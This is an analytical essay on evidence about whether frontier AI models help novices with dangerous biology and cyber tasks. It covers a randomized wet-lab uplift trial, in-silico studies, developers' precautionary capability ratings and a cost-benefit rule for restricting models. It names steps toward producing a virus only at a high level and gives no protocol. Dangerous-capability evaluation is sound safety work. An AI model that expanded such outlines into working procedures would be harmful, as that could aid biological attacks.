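Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus versions of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that had no safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions.

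The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed it, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed unaided, that interval corresponds to a success rate with a model of about 1.6% to 17%.

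Other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced people's chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

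### Why the result shows neither safety nor danger

The trial had too few successes to reliably detect a fairly large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, far above what they observed. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard approximation, they would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

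By Bayes' rule, such a result should change anyone's mind only a little. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that models double the odds and an 80% chance that they make no difference.

1. If models do double the odds, the trial misses the effect 64% of the time. This path has a probability of 0.20 × 0.64 = 0.128.
2. If they make no difference, the trial correctly finds nothing about 95% of the time. This path has a probability of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.
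3. After a result that isn't significant, the chance that models double the odds is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.76), or about 14%.

So the official's estimate should fall from 20% to 14%. It might fall slightly further, because the group with models did a little worse in the core sequence, but not nearly enough to dismiss the possibility. The trial had a better chance, 73%, of detecting a tripling of the odds, so an official who began with a 20% estimate for that should lower it to about 7%.

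The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. Participants had a working laboratory and all their materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But they could use the models only during sessions, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for help. Developers have released several generations of models since the trial, so Hong and colleagues' warning against treating the results as a worst-case estimate matters more now than it did in February.

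Results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them. The two studies are compatible, since a model can give good answers and still be little help to someone whose cells keep dying. In the Boston trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

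Anthropic's own study of Mythos Preview also tested only written plans. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, then counted how many of 18 possible errors, each enough to ruin the work, the procedure contained. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody wrote a complete procedure. Mythos Preview, the newest model, probably helped most, but the results can't be used to rank the models reliably because each group had only 10 to 12 people and the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day.

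### Acting before the evidence is clear

Developers often have to choose a release date before they have better evidence. Some use precautionary classification, which means treating a model as though it has crossed a capability threshold because they can't rule out that it has.

| Model | What the developer had not established | Why it acted anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Whether it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | It clearly beat the previous model on some related tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from earlier models |
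| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Whether it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm | It improved slightly on models that were already close to High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Whether it reached High in cybersecurity | It was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's preliminary tests |

Anthropic's policy at the time put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. The company had to apply stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, or if it had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) observes that ruling out the need for stronger protections takes longer as models approach a threshold. The company had also decided in advance to apply these protections to its next leading model, so that it would have them ready before it needed them and could start improving them.

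The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They also found wrong details that could delay a moderately experienced person by months. The way small improvements add up from one model to the next influenced OpenAI's classification of the agent. OpenAI reported that it classified GPT-5 the same way the following month, again without definitive evidence.

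OpenAI used three preliminary tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, covering the discovery of flaws, complete attacks and consistency. It considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The rating may have depended on a few attempts. OpenAI judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough for High, but that model scored 87% on the consistency test and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a gap of about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges with three attempts each). GPT-5.3-Codex also did much better than GPT-5.2-Codex in the simulated networks, which makes the decision look less arbitrary.

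The companies released all three models with extra safeguards. For GPT-5.3-Codex, these included sending high-risk requests to a less capable model, which OpenAI expected to affect very little traffic (OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*). People who often used GPT-5.3-Codex's riskier security functions had to verify their identity.

Readers can easily mistake a precautionary rating for a test finding. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman described GPT-5.3-Codex as OpenAI's first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity, although the company's launch post said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. OpenAI uses the same label when the evidence is stronger, as when it wrote that test results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model with extra training in biology, met the High threshold. With Astra, it first said that it could not rule out Critical ability and later concluded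 that the model had it. Developers could avoid this confusion by reporting "High, shown by tests" and "High, not ruled out" separately.

### A rule for deciding under uncertainty

The reasoning behind a precaution can be written as a short rule, which is to restrict a model when

*p* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the capability is real, *H* is the harm that the restriction would avert if the capability is real, and *C* is the loss that the restriction would cause, including benefits that users would miss and any harm that defenders could have prevented with the model.

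The rule follows from comparing the two possibilities. Restricting the model gains *H* − *C* if the capability is real and loses *C* if it isn't. Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities gives *p*(*H* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)*C*, which simplifies to *pH* − *C*. Restriction is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could help novices cause serious harm. Withholding the model would avert 200 units of harm if that is true, and would lose 30 units of value either way. The expected harm averted is 0.20 × 200 = 40 units, which is more than the 30 lost, so withholding the model is better than releasing it without restrictions.

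It may not be the best option, though. Suppose the developer could instead release the model with safeguards that would avert 120 units of harm at a loss of only 4.

| Option | Net benefit at *p* = 14% | At *p* = 20% | At *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | −2 | 10 | 70 |
| Release it with safeguards | 13 | 20 | 56 |

At 20%, both options pass the rule, but safeguards do twice as much good. Withholding is better only when *p* is above about 33%, because the extra harm it is expected to avert (80 units × *p*) then exceeds its extra cost of 26 units. This may be why developers that can't rule out a capability usually add safeguards and release the model.

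The 14% column uses the official's estimate after a trial like Hong and colleagues' finds no significant effect. At that estimate, withholding is no longer worthwhile, but safeguards still are. Since the result changes the decision about withholding but not the one about safeguards, asking whether it shows that a model is "safe" isn't very useful.

*H* is the harm the restriction would avert, not all the harm the capability could cause. If attackers can already download a close substitute, withholding the model might avert only 20 units of harm instead of 200. The expected benefit would then be 4 units, well below the cost of 30, even if the model were as capable as the developer feared.

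### Whether this lets fear replace evidence

Critics can object that a large enough *H* justifies restricting anything. If someone claims that a model could cause a million units of harm, the rule supports withholding the model whenever *p* is above 0.003%, and no test can lower an estimate of *p* that far. Few people can check a claim about a catastrophe that has never happened. Restrictions also burden honest users, such as a security researcher whose work a monitor mistakes for an attack.

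Saturated tests make this objection stronger. Once a model has passed every test a developer would use to rule out a capability, those tests can't rule it out for a more capable successor either. "Cannot rule out" then applies to every new model by default, even if the developer has learned nothing new about the danger.

The usual reply is that a developer that releases a model and waits for proof of danger before adding precautions is acting as though *p* were zero, and the proof might be an attack. Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar argument about ChatGPT agent. Fortune (2025) reported that he could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI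 for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence.

The reply shows that a developer can't avoid choosing, but not that it should choose restriction. It is convincing for safeguards that cost little and interrupt few users, but much weaker for withholding a model or ordering a company to switch one off, where *C* is large and defenders bear part of it. When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 in June, Anthropic argued that much weaker models could produce the same exploit. If that was correct, *H* was small and the rule would have counted against the suspension, even if the capability was real.

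Developers can also limit how much fear influences their decisions. OpenAI chose its preliminary cyber tests before GPT-5.3-Codex passed them, so its decision rested on more than a general worry. It had also warned in November 2025, when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below the High threshold, that models would probably cross it soon. If a company publishes its estimates of *p*, *H* and *C*, even as rough ranges, others can see whether a restriction depends on the evidence or on the size of the imagined disaster.

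A precaution should also have a way to end. Anthropic wrote that it might remove the stronger protections from Claude Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it did not say what result would be enough or when it would decide. Setting both in advance would give a developer a reason to build harder tests or pay for a larger trial.
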